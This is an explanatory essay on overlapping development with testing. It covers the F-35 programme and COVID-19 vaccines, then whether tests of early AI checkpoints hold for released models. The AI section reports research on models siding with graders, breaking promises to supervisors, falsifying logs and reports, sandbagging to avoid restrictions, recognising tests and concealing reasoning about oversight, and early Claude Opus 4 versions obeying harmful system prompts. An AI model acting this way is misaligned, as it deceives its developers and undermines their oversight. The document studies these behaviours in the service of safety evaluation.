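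Suppose 20 projects would each take 18 months with design and testing done in sequence. With overlap, 12 of them finish in 13 months, and the other 8 run into problems that would stretch them to 30 months. If the company cancels those 8, the database contains only the 12 successes, and overlap seems to save five months. Had all 20 continued, they would have averaged 19.8 months, 1.8 months longer than without overlap.

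A study of completed projects will tend to underestimate the worst results of any risky practice because it leaves out projects that were abandoned. This holds even though companies don't cancel every troubled project and also abandon projects that don't overlap design and testing. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing a group of projects at the start and following all of them, including those that fail.

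### Faster to market, with what faults?

Completion time is also an incomplete measure of success. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, more overlap shortened the project but left more errors in the product, so a researcher who recorded only the completion date would count the added overlap as an improvement.

In *Essays On Accelerated Product Development*, Cankurtaran reports a meta-analysis in which development speed had an average correlation of 0.31 with new product success. This moderate correlation gives some reason to doubt that faster development generally produces worse products. But success includes commercial results, and a product can sell well despite its faults.

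Cankurtaran also warns that nobody has shown whether speed helps a product succeed or whether companies that are good at making products also become fast. The analysis uses simple correlations, so it could miss a pattern in which moderate speed helps and extreme speed does harm.

Bendoly and Chao (2016), in *How Excessive Stage Time Reduction in NPD Negatively Impacts Market Value*, found such a pattern. They used project data from 107 companies to compare how long each stage took before and after the companies invested in changes to their development process. Comparing each company with its own past means that lasting differences between companies distort the results less than they would in a one-time survey.

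The companies mostly shortened the late stages. Cutting the time spent on beta testing, in which outside users try a product before its full release, was associated with better market performance up to a point. Cuts beyond that were associated with worse performance. Bendoly and Chao found the same pattern for technical implementation.

One plausible explanation is that moderate cuts remove wasted time, while deeper cuts leave too little time to find and correct faults. But market performance also depends on prices, competitors and customers' tastes. A shorter test also doesn't always mean more overlap, since a company can cut a test from eight weeks to four and still wait for the results before doing anything else.

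## Two public programmes: the F-35 fighter and COVID-19 vaccines

Companies that cut tests short rarely publish what later went wrong with the product. Public programmes leave a fuller record because auditors follow them for years after the first deliveries. The Pentagon bought F-35 fighters and the US government ordered COVID-19 vaccines, both on a very large scale, before anyone knew whether they worked as intended. During testing, the fighters went into service but the vaccines stayed in storage.

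### Nine hundred aircraft before the end of testing

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions, for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Development began in October 2001, under a plan to develop, test and produce the aircraft at the same time. In *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that production would start before tests had shown acceptable performance. According to GAO's 2007 *Joint Strike Fighter* report, the Pentagon replied that its approach met the intent of its own policy and that further limits on production were unnecessary.

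The first production orders were small. GAO reported in 2009 that the Pentagon had bought 2 aircraft by 2007 and 14 by 2008, with less than 1 percent of the flight tests complete. At that time, the Pentagon planned to have bought a total of 360 by 2013 and to finish the flight tests in 2014. The tests soon fell behind. The plan called for 34 percent of them to be complete in 2011, but GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) put the figure at about 21 percent.

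The Pentagon responded by buying more slowly, which reduced the overlap but did not end it. In 2002 it planned to buy 1,591 aircraft by 2017, but by 2012 it had cut that number to 365.

The main gate was the decision to begin full-rate production, which should come after operational tests under realistic combat conditions. The 2001 plan scheduled this decision for 2012, and later plans moved it to 2013, 2016 and 2019. The last long delay came from waiting for a simulator that testers needed for 64 scenarios they couldn't stage with real aircraft. The simulator was ready in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, as GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) records.

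By then the gate was almost a formality. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reported that more than 900 aircraft had been delivered to the United States and its allies, and the factory was making over 125 a year. If the last tests had gone badly, the Pentagon could have stopped buying, but it would still have owned a large fleet with the faults the tests had found.

### What the repairs cost

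By 2012 the programme had spent or committed at least $373 million to correct faults in aircraft it had already bought. This was in addition to more than $1 billion in cost overruns on the first four production contracts, which covered 63 aircraft.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) reported that all 213 aircraft delivered by then would need retrofits. Officials estimated that the retrofits would cost $1.4 billion in total, including fixes for faults that operational tests might still reveal. That was enough to buy about ten more aircraft at the average price at the time, but less than half a percent of the programme's estimated $406 billion acquisition cost.

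This low estimate of the cost of overlap covers only changes made to aircraft after delivery. It leaves out delays and the extra work of maintaining a fleet whose aircraft differ. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) cites programme officials as saying that the F-35s in service have several configurations, each with its own maintenance practices and spare parts.

The estimate was also made before many of the faults were known. When Lockheed Martin wants to deliver an aircraft that doesn't fully meet the contract, it files a request for a "major variance". GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that the company had filed 830 different requests, of which 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Programme officials attributed them largely to the decision to overlap development and production. Durability tests revealed many of the faults, such as parts that cracked early or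 wore out before the required 8,000 flight hours. Like the cylinder-head test at the British engine maker, these tests show little until parts have had time to wear, so they are a poor basis for starting production early.

Nobody knows what the open faults will cost in total. The officials said that most were low risk and that there were plans to close all of them, but they couldn't provide supporting data because the details were in hundreds of separate documents. After more than twenty years, the programme has no reliable figure for d_x in the earlier inequality.

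A much larger cost comes from the engine. In 2008 Lockheed Martin discovered that the aircraft's cooling system would need more air pressure from the engine than expected. It asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but officials decided that a redesign would by then cost too much and take too long. The engine therefore works harder and wears out sooner, which has added an estimated $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost. A sequential programme might also have misjudged the cooling, so overlap can't be blamed for the whole sum. But the aircraft had been in production for about seven years when the company made its request, which probably made a redesign harder.

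### A year of refused deliveries

The programme repeated the pattern with an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of new processors, memory, sensors and software. Lockheed Martin was due to deliver the first aircraft with TR-3 in July 2023. The hardware was late and the software was unstable. Some test pilots had to restart their radar mid-flight.

Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft at the contracted rate anyway. It had too few of the new processors, so workers reused eight sets of TR-3 hardware, installing a set in each aircraft during assembly and removing it before they finished. The military refused to accept the completed aircraft until the upgrade worked, and the company parked them at its own sites. The Pentagon withheld the number of parked aircraft from the public, though officials later said it was potentially more than 100.

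The Pentagon refused to accept new aircraft for about a year. In July 2024 it began taking aircraft that could fly but were not ready for combat, and withheld about $5 million of the payment for each. It had accepted 174 of them by May 2025. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days. In 2025 officials expected the first combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 in 2026, three years behind schedule.

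Accepting the aircraft let pilots train on them and reduced the risk that a storm at a crowded parking site would damage dozens of new fighters at once, with the Pentagon liable for much of the damage. But the episode shows how hard it is to keep refusing deliveries while production continues. Every month added more parked aircraft, until Lockheed Martin was close to running out of space. Slowing production would have eased some of the pressure, but GAO found that the programme still planned to increase it in the near term.

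Across the US fleet, the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in the 2021 financial year to 44 percent in 2025. Air Force officials attributed the fall in 2025 partly to new aircraft arriving without working software, and partly to corrosion and a shortage of parts. The programme office's own review also found that the office had prioritised buying aircraft over building up repair facilities. The TR-3 delay therefore explains only part of the decline, and none of the decline before 2024.

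### Why officials chose to overlap

Pentagon officials have disagreed about the overlap. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the acting head of acquisition, called it "acquisition malpractice" to have started producing the F-35 so early. In 2018 programme officials defended fixing some faults after full-rate production had begun. Birchler, Groo and Christle (2009), in *Design Build Concurrency*, interviewed Navy and Pentagon officials and found that few of them saw overlap as a clear cause of higher costs. Officials may choose overlap because they need a weapon urgently, or because they want to keep skilled design and production teams together, since a company that lays people off between stages has to hire and train new ones. A long wait can also add risk, because suppliers may stop making the electronic parts that engineers have tested, and the replacements are less proven.

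Some reasons for overlap are less respectable. Glass notes that contractors may favour it because the government commits production money sooner, and that managers may want the weapon delivered before they move to another job. Birchler and colleagues add that planners sometimes underestimate the risk. For example, they may assume that a part arriving a week late will delay a ship by a week, when the harbour is about to freeze and the real delay is two or three months.

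Waiting until the operational tests were over to build F-35s for service would certainly have been expensive. The Pentagon's pilots would have had none before late 2023, whereas the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015. According to GAO's 2013 report *Joint Strike Fighter*, the services were already spending about $8 billion to keep older aircraft flying and buy others because the F-35 was late.

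This comparison makes overlap look somewhat better than it was. If no aircraft had been in production, the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to finish the simulator sooner. It could also have taken a middle course and bought just enough aircraft each year for tests and training until the design settled. The cuts in purchases before 2012 were a late move in that direction.

### Is the F-35 typical?

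GAO has long named overlap as a major driver of the F-35's rising cost, but it also blames the programme's start in 2001 without mature technology or a solid design. In Krishnan and colleagues' terms, evolution was slow and sensitivity was high, and for that combination they advise splitting up the information or working in sequence. One programme can't show how much of the cost increase came from the overlap and how much from the immature technology and design.

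Comparisons across programmes offer surprisingly little support for the auditors' view. Glass found only a modest correlation between overlap and cost growth in 14 weapons from the 1970s. The link is clearer in the averages for his three groups.

| Planned overlap of testing and production | Weapons | Unit cost as a share of the plan | Delay as a share of planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 288% | 49% |
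| Medium | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 193% | 59% |

The weapons with the most overlap had the largest cost overruns but the shortest delays. The Copperhead artillery shell, whose unit cost was more than five times the original plan, greatly raised the high-overlap group's average cost. Without it, the average falls to 208 percent, below that of the medium-overlap group.

By Glass's measure the F-35 would be at the top of the high group, since its operational tests began years after its first production contracts, but its cost growth would not stand out. The cost per aircraft, including development, rose from $81 million in the 2001 plan to about $164 million in the December 2017 estimate, or 203 percent of the plan. The average for Glass's 14 weapons is 234 percent. His figures include the high inflation of the 1970s, so the F-35 did worse than this comparison suggests, but it was not unusual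 for a weapon's price to double.

Birchler and colleagues wanted a larger sample and cleaner measurements. They started with 43 mature programmes and kept the 28 with complete enough records, including the F-22 fighter, the V-22 tiltrotor and the Virginia-class submarine. They measured overlap as the share of development money that Congress authorised in the same years as production money. They also adjusted for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons bought, because a shorter production run makes each unit more expensive even if nothing goes wrong.

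The team found no U-shaped curve to support officials' suggestion that a moderate amount of overlap would be best. In results published in Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal* (2011), a curve based on planned overlap explained about 14 percent of the variation in production cost growth, and about 2 percent once the team left out a single extreme programme. Actual overlap explained none of it. The team also cites a 2006 RAND Corporation study that found only a very weak link.

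In one comparison that left out the extreme case, however, programmes with less than 30 percent planned overlap had average cost growth of about 110 percent, compared with about 50 percent for those with more. The difference was statistically significant, but the team chose the 30 percent line after looking at the data, which makes a significant result easier to find. The difference could also arise if officials schedule more overlap for familiar weapons than for risky new ones, as the product developers in Cankurtaran's experiment did.

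Both samples also leave out failures such as the abandoned DIVAD gun, because Glass studied only weapons that the military had produced and deployed, and Birchler and colleagues studied only programmes that had reached initial service. The later study's measure of overlap is also loose. A shipyard that builds a hull while engineers finish a few engine-room parts counts as overlapping, even if the hull is in no danger of rework.

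These studies rule out a simple pattern in which more overlap means a bigger overrun, but they don't show that overlap is harmless. Birchler and colleagues conclude that overlap probably raises costs only in particular circumstances, which they leave to later research. Immature technology is an obvious candidate, and the F-35 had a lot of it.

### Making vaccines before the results

A new vaccine normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, and phase 2 does so in several hundred. In phase 3, tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill. A company usually waits for the results of one phase before it pays for the next, and it puts off large-scale manufacturing because most candidates fail. The process often takes ten years or more.

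In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to shorten this for COVID-19. The programme kept all three phases but let them overlap. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020 and started phase 2 at the end of May. It started phase 3 on 27 July, while phase 2 was still running. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech combined the phases in a single trial and began the large final part on 27 July too.

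The bigger change was that companies manufactured doses on a commercial scale during the trials. The government took on much of the financial risk, and by mid-August 2020 it had committed up to $10.8 billion to six vaccines.

| Developer | Committed by mid-August 2020 | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | $2.1 billion | Never authorised |
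| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | Never authorised |

The contracts divided the risk differently. The government paid Moderna to develop its vaccine as well as to supply it. It would pay Pfizer $1.95 billion only for doses delivered after authorisation, so Pfizer would have borne the loss if the trial had failed.

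People outside a trial still could not receive a vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised it. In June 2020 the agency told companies that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. In October it added that companies should follow at least half of the participants in a phase 3 trial for two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

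The second condition delayed Pfizer's application. The company announced on 9 November that its vaccine seemed more than 90 percent effective, but it didn't apply for authorisation until 20 November, when it had enough safety data. Its trial had about 44,000 participants. Of the 170 who fell ill with COVID-19 in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. In the main analysis of Moderna's trial, which had about 30,000 participants, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill.

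Pfizer's first doses left its factory in Michigan two days after authorisation. In a sequential programme, the company would have begun preparing for mass production only after authorisation. But early manufacturing didn't remove every bottleneck. The government originally hoped for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

### Doses that nobody used

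Two of the six vaccines never reached the American public through the programme. The first version of the Sanofi and GSK vaccine produced too weak an immune response in older people, and AstraZeneca never obtained US authorisation. The government was ordering vaccines before the results were in, so it had backed several candidates, expecting some to fail.

The largest known destruction of doses had a different cause. The contractor Emergent BioSolutions was making both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines in one Baltimore plant. In early 2021 it found that ingredients of one had contaminated a batch of the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. Further problems followed, and congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that manufacturing failures at Emergent had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

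Those doses weren't unusable because of a trial result, so they don't show that manufacturing before the trials ended was a mistake. They do suggest that it was a mistake to expand so quickly at a plant with weak quality control. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant, so the contaminated batch never reached a patient, and the company's enormous quantity of unusable vaccine only had to be thrown away.

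That cost has to be weighed against the harm from delay. In January 2021 COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day, so getting a working vaccine even a few weeks earlier was worth far more than the price of the doses.

### Losses with a limit

Ordering a product before its test is over can be a good bet even if failure is quite likely. Suppose a government orders $1.5 billion worth of a vaccine that has a 60 percent chance of success. If the vaccine works, the government would have bought the doses anyway, and it gains some months. If the vaccine fails, the government loses $1.5 billion. The early order pays off on average if

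0.6 × (value of the months gained) > 0.4 × $1.5 billion

so the months need to be worth more than $1 billion. The figures are invented, but the calculation is possible only because the government knows the most it can lose when it signs the contract.

That limit disappears once people use the product. The loss then depends on how many people use it, how long a fault goes unnoticed and what the fault does in the meantime. The military can pay to repair most faults in an F-35, but it can't undo a crash. In December 2022 an F-35B crashed, partly because a fuel tube in its engine vibrated, and the programme stopped engine deliveries until it had found the cause. Every aircraft in service before the discovery was exposed to the problem, though GAO does not say that a slower programme would have found it sooner.

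Both programmes show the difference between a product in storage and one in use. The F-35s that Lockheed Martin parked in 2023 and 2024 were in storage, like vaccines awaiting use, although the jets were too expensive to discard. A vaccine can't be recovered once it has been injected. In April 2021 US health officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women, among about 6.8 million people vaccinated, developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. The pause protected people who were still waiting, but it couldn't help those who had already had the injection.

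A longer trial would probably not have revealed very rare side effects. If a side effect affects one person in a million, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has about a 2 percent chance of including a case. The trials the FDA required before authorisation could catch common harms and leave only rare ones to find later, when doctors were watching for them. The F-35 programme delivered aircraft before it had finished testing for ordinary problems such as cracks, so those problems could also turn up in service.

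An AI model can fall into either category, depending on whether its developer reviews it before use or puts it to work while tests continue. A company that has trained a model but not yet used it can delete it and lose only what it spent on training.

Waiting also causes harm that can't be undone. Some people caught COVID-19 and died in the weeks between Pfizer's first results and the FDA's decision, and earlier authorisation would have saved some of them. The agency was weighing those deaths against possible harm from a vaccine that tens of millions of healthy people would receive within a few months. Two months of follow-up was a compromise, and manufacturing doses during that time made the wait much less harmful.

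## Experiments on whether early test results hold for the finished AI model

How useful it is to test a checkpoint depends on evolution, which here means whether safety-relevant information settles early in training or keeps changing until the end. Researchers can check this by running the same test on several checkpoints, or before and after a stage of training. So far they have found examples of both early settling and continued change.

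Developers usually train a model in stages. They first train a base model to predict text (pretraining). They then train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program, scores what the model does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Safety training can come at any stage.

### Siding with the grader

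A model can earn high scores by doing what its developer intends or by doing whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and describes a way to measure it.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For the first copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and the developer preferred single ones. For the second, they stated the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference. The documents give the developer the opposite preference because the model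 might otherwise treat the grader's preference as evidence of the developer's.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three choices of coding style, both directions, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not just better at absorbing documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but small or uncertain on two of the four main evaluations.

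They then tested something more serious than quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

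The right-hand column shows a risk in relying on a repeated test. When the model expects the test to reward honesty, the late checkpoint looks better than the early one, breaking its promise 9 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. The same checkpoint breaks its promise far more often when it expects a reward for doing so. Repeating an honesty test on the final version may therefore not be enough unless the testers also vary what the model expects the grader to reward.

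Two checks support the method. It identified most of the models that the researchers had trained to please one party. It also detected a change in two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second.

However, the o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. Training a checkpoint on invented documents also changes the model slightly, and Højmark and colleagues have to assume that it changes only the intended beliefs.

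*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was the first attempt to repeat the study on another model, and it did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could just mean a poor set-up. They had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They also cite a report by Anthropic that its Claude Fable 5 model increasingly distinguished, during training, between environments that were easy to cheat in and ones that were hard to cheat in. So o3 may not be the only model that changes in this way, but a developer can't assume that its own model will.

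In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. These audits would give early warning, but if the tendency keeps growing, an audit halfway through training can't rule out reward-seeking in the final model.

### Why a trait can spread late

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures behind such changes. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out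 what the grader rewards could help in both a coding test and a negotiation exercise, while a trick for passing one kind of coding test is useless in the negotiation.

The online essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which even a habit that starts out very rare can dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough.

A simple calculation, which comes from neither work, shows what this could mean for early tests. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers show some trait, and each stage of training triples the trait's odds because answers with it score higher. Over five stages, the share of answers with the trait rises from 1 percent to 3, 8, 21, 45 and 71 percent. The share grows slowly at first because the trait seldom appears, so training has few chances to reward it.

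A team that tests only after the second stage finds the trait in 8 percent of answers and might treat it as a minor problem. A team that tests at the start and after each of the first two stages can see the odds tripling and roughly predict later results. The forecast would fail if the developer changed the grader or added safety training. Still, several early results can be much more useful than one, even if none is close to the final value.

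### Models that recognise tests

Some changes during training affect how reliable the tests are. If a model learns to tell when it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traced this through the same o3 run. In tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the run included no training on alignment scenarios. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. More general reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task increased in both kinds of test. It also increased in a test where the model's reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

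Late in the run, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. The researchers had to read a great deal of its reasoning by hand to notice this. An automatic search designed using an early checkpoint might have missed these words.

A model's ability to recognize tests can also level off early, at least by some measures. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) followed two sizes of Olmo 3 through four stages of training. It used a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary user messages. The probe worked to some extent in the base models and better after supervised fine-tuning, and its performance changed little after that.

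Olmo answered 1,000 honesty questions three times each, and the researchers also had another AI model judge how often the answers showed any sign that Olmo recognized it was being tested.

| Training stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

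After the base stage, nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. In the smaller model they levelled off after fine-tuning, as the probe's results did, but in the larger one they rose again at the last stage. The two measures also differed on individual questions, as the model was hardly more likely to mention testing when the probe rated a question as test-like. A developer therefore can't conclude from one stable measure that test recognition has stopped changing.

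The probe's results may partly reflect differences in subject and style, because the ordinary messages came from real conversations and the test questions came from published benchmarks.

Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested. If test recognition rises during training, testing an early checkpoint has an advantage, since the model is less likely to recognize the test. A late test covers the finished model, but its results may be harder to trust. It makes sense to keep both results and examine any difference between them.

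### What later training does to safety

The o3 checkpoints above came before safety training, so a developer would expect some of their faults to disappear before release. OpenAI compared the last of these checkpoints with the released o3 model, and the results of two tests moved in opposite directions.

| Test | Bad behaviour at the late checkpoint | Bad behaviour in the released model |
|---|---|---|
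| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

A developer that relied on the checkpoint would have worried far too much about the first problem and too little about the second. OpenAI describes increases like the second as rare, but an unexpected increase is more dangerous than an unexpected decrease because developers are unlikely to prepare for a problem that a test seems to have ruled out.

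Even the good result in the log test is hard to interpret, because the model's open reasoning about oversight also fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of cases. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

If the developer does its safety training first, further training can undo some of it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) summarises several earlier studies in which even training on harmless examples made chat models more willing to answer harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines models that became less safe after only 300 small steps of fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that reasoning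 about reward increased when they gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

Plaut expected the same erosion in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, but mostly didn't find it. The experiment used 144 simulated tasks, such as freeing up disk space without deleting important files. Four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored poorly on safety at first, even though their developers had trained them for it. Plaut trained each model for safety on half the tasks, then for helpfulness, and tested it on the other half.

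To measure how much of the safety lasted, Plaut also trained models for helpfulness alone. The share that persisted is

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness only)

Suppose a model trained only for helpfulness scores 1, one trained only for safety scores 2, and one trained for safety and then helpfulness scores 1.84. The last model has kept 84 percent of the gain from safety training, which was the average in the experiment. A safety test between the two rounds of training would have somewhat overstated the final model's safety but been broadly correct.

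One reason may be that Plaut's training method penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, which in the second round was the safety-trained version. Plaut also suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in these tasks, so the helpfulness training did little to discourage the safe habits. Neither explanation would necessarily hold in a long reinforcement learning run on a much larger model.

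Safety also lasted in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which taught models about safety between pretraining and fine-tuning. The models still resisted most attacks after fine-tuning that contained no safety examples, and reinforcement learning then made them both safer and more useful.

Results can also vary from one checkpoint to the next. In *SafeBranch* (2026), which studied agents in simulated environments, the safety of agents trained with one method dipped at step 70 and reached its best level at step 90. But each checkpoint was tested on only 32 tasks, so a single task moves the score by about 3 percentage points, and a true success rate of 50 percent could easily be measured as anything from 35 to 65 percent. A dip of that size may be chance. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint using the same 32 tasks they used to report some of its results, which tends to make its score too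 high. A company that tests many checkpoints and releases the one with the best safety score would have the same problem, and could avoid it by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks.

### When early results predict later ones

Some properties of a model change predictably during training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al., 2026) reports that the early part of a reinforcement learning run predicts later changes to a model's parameters surprisingly well. According to the paper's 2025 version, most of the improvement in reasoning comes from change in a single direction, and this change is almost linear. The researchers could therefore stop training early and extrapolate the remaining change, which kept more than 96 percent of the final reasoning performance across 13 models and made training up to 2.5 times as fast.

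Evolution can therefore be fast for average reasoning ability, which is useful for tests of dangerous abilities that depend on general reasoning. This is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a model could have 96 percent of the fully trained version's reasoning performance and still differ from it in how often it lies. A straight line also predicts results later in the same stage better than results in a new stage with a different purpose.

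The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that uses measurements taken during training to predict a harmful behaviour called reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, the method ranks them correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is accurate enough to decide where to look first, but the method is wrong too often to replace a test of the final model.

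The survey also covers attempts to forecast whether a model will memorise a particular piece of training data, using smaller models or partly trained checkpoints. A missed warning is far more serious than a false alarm, because it means training a full model that can leak private text, while a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute. The same reasoning applies to many safety tests. Preparing safeguards against an ability that later fades wastes some effort, but failing to prepare for one that appears late could be much worse.

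*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm that uses a model's internal activity to detect when training on a narrow task has made the model behave badly in general. On 468 checkpoints that the researchers hadn't used to build it, the alarm and a separate safety test agreed 96.4 percent of the time on whether a checkpoint was dangerous. The alarm measures each checkpoint as it is now, so a developer could use it to decide when to repeat the expensive tests, but not to predict their results.

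Most of these studies cover small open models or a single run, and runs can differ by chance. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it score its own answers. The 60 versions ended up with very different personalities, including one that called itself the Guardian Angel of China. A fixed grader would probably have kept them more alike, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that the next run will develop like the last.

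### The cost of repeating tests

Since some early results will be out of date, a developer has to repeat part of its testing on the final version. An invented example shows how this affects the schedule. Suppose a full evaluation takes 30 days and starts 20 days before the final checkpoint is ready. When it is ready, 20 days of tests are finished and 10 days remain. If a share r of the finished tests needs repeating, and a repeat takes as long as the original, the evaluation ends

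10 + 20r

days after the final checkpoint. If the developer had waited for the final checkpoint before testing anything, it would have ended after 30 days, so early testing saves 20(1 − r) days.

| Share of finished tests repeated | Evaluation ends after | Days saved | Total testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 20 | 30 days |
| A quarter | 15 days | 15 | 35 days |
| Half | 20 days | 10 | 40 days |
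| All | 30 days | 0 | 50 days |

Testing early never makes the developer finish later. Even if every early result turns out to be useless, the developer finishes on the same day as if it had waited. It does require extra testing, which could delay the evaluation of another model if testers or their computers are in short supply.

The main danger is that the developer skips the repeat tests. The evaluation then ends after 10 days whatever the true value of r. If half of the early results no longer hold, the developer appears to save 20 days instead of 10, but gains the extra 10 only by relying on outdated results from an earlier version of the model. Any fault that appeared after the early tests may then become an escaped error.

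Nobody knows r in advance, but a developer can roughly estimate it by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose the 20 days covered 40 tests of equal length, and 8 of them would now give a different result. Repeating 10 tests takes five days and has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the 8, in which case the developer should repeat the rest. If only one of the 40 results has changed, the sample has a 25 percent chance of including it. A sample of this size can therefore reveal widespread changes but will probably miss a single important one, so tests for the most serious dangers need repeating on the final version whatever the sample shows.

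The order of the tests also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measures safety after pretraining, after instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions) and again after harmless training on maths problems. A developer could keep similar records for its own models to learn which tests give results that usually hold from one stage to the next. It could then run those tests early and leave the others, perhaps those of honesty and behaviour under oversight, for the final checkpoint. Krishnan and colleagues call this divisive overlap. If it reduced r from 0.5 to 0.2, the evaluation would end 14 days after the final checkpoint instead of 20.

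## What AI companies' records show about testing during development

Few AI companies publish enough for outsiders to work out how many early test results still hold for the finished model. But companies' reports often show when a fault arose, when someone found it, and what people had built on the model by then.

### Faults that Anthropic found before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes tests of several checkpoints, which the company calls "snapshots". Testers generally repeated all evaluations of dangerous abilities on each one. Some snapshots did better on tests about weapons, and others on tests of hacking or working independently. As a precaution, Anthropic gave the scores from every snapshot, not only the last, to the executives who chose the safeguards. If an early snapshot could do something dangerous and a later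 one apparently couldn't, the difference might just be chance.

The company also looked for harmful behaviour throughout fine-tuning. The most serious fault was that early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts. A system prompt contains instructions that a business using the model places at the start of each conversation. In simulated tests, these versions followed such prompts to look for weapons-grade nuclear material and to give advice on attacking infrastructure. In a test about selling sham medical products, they complied in almost every case.

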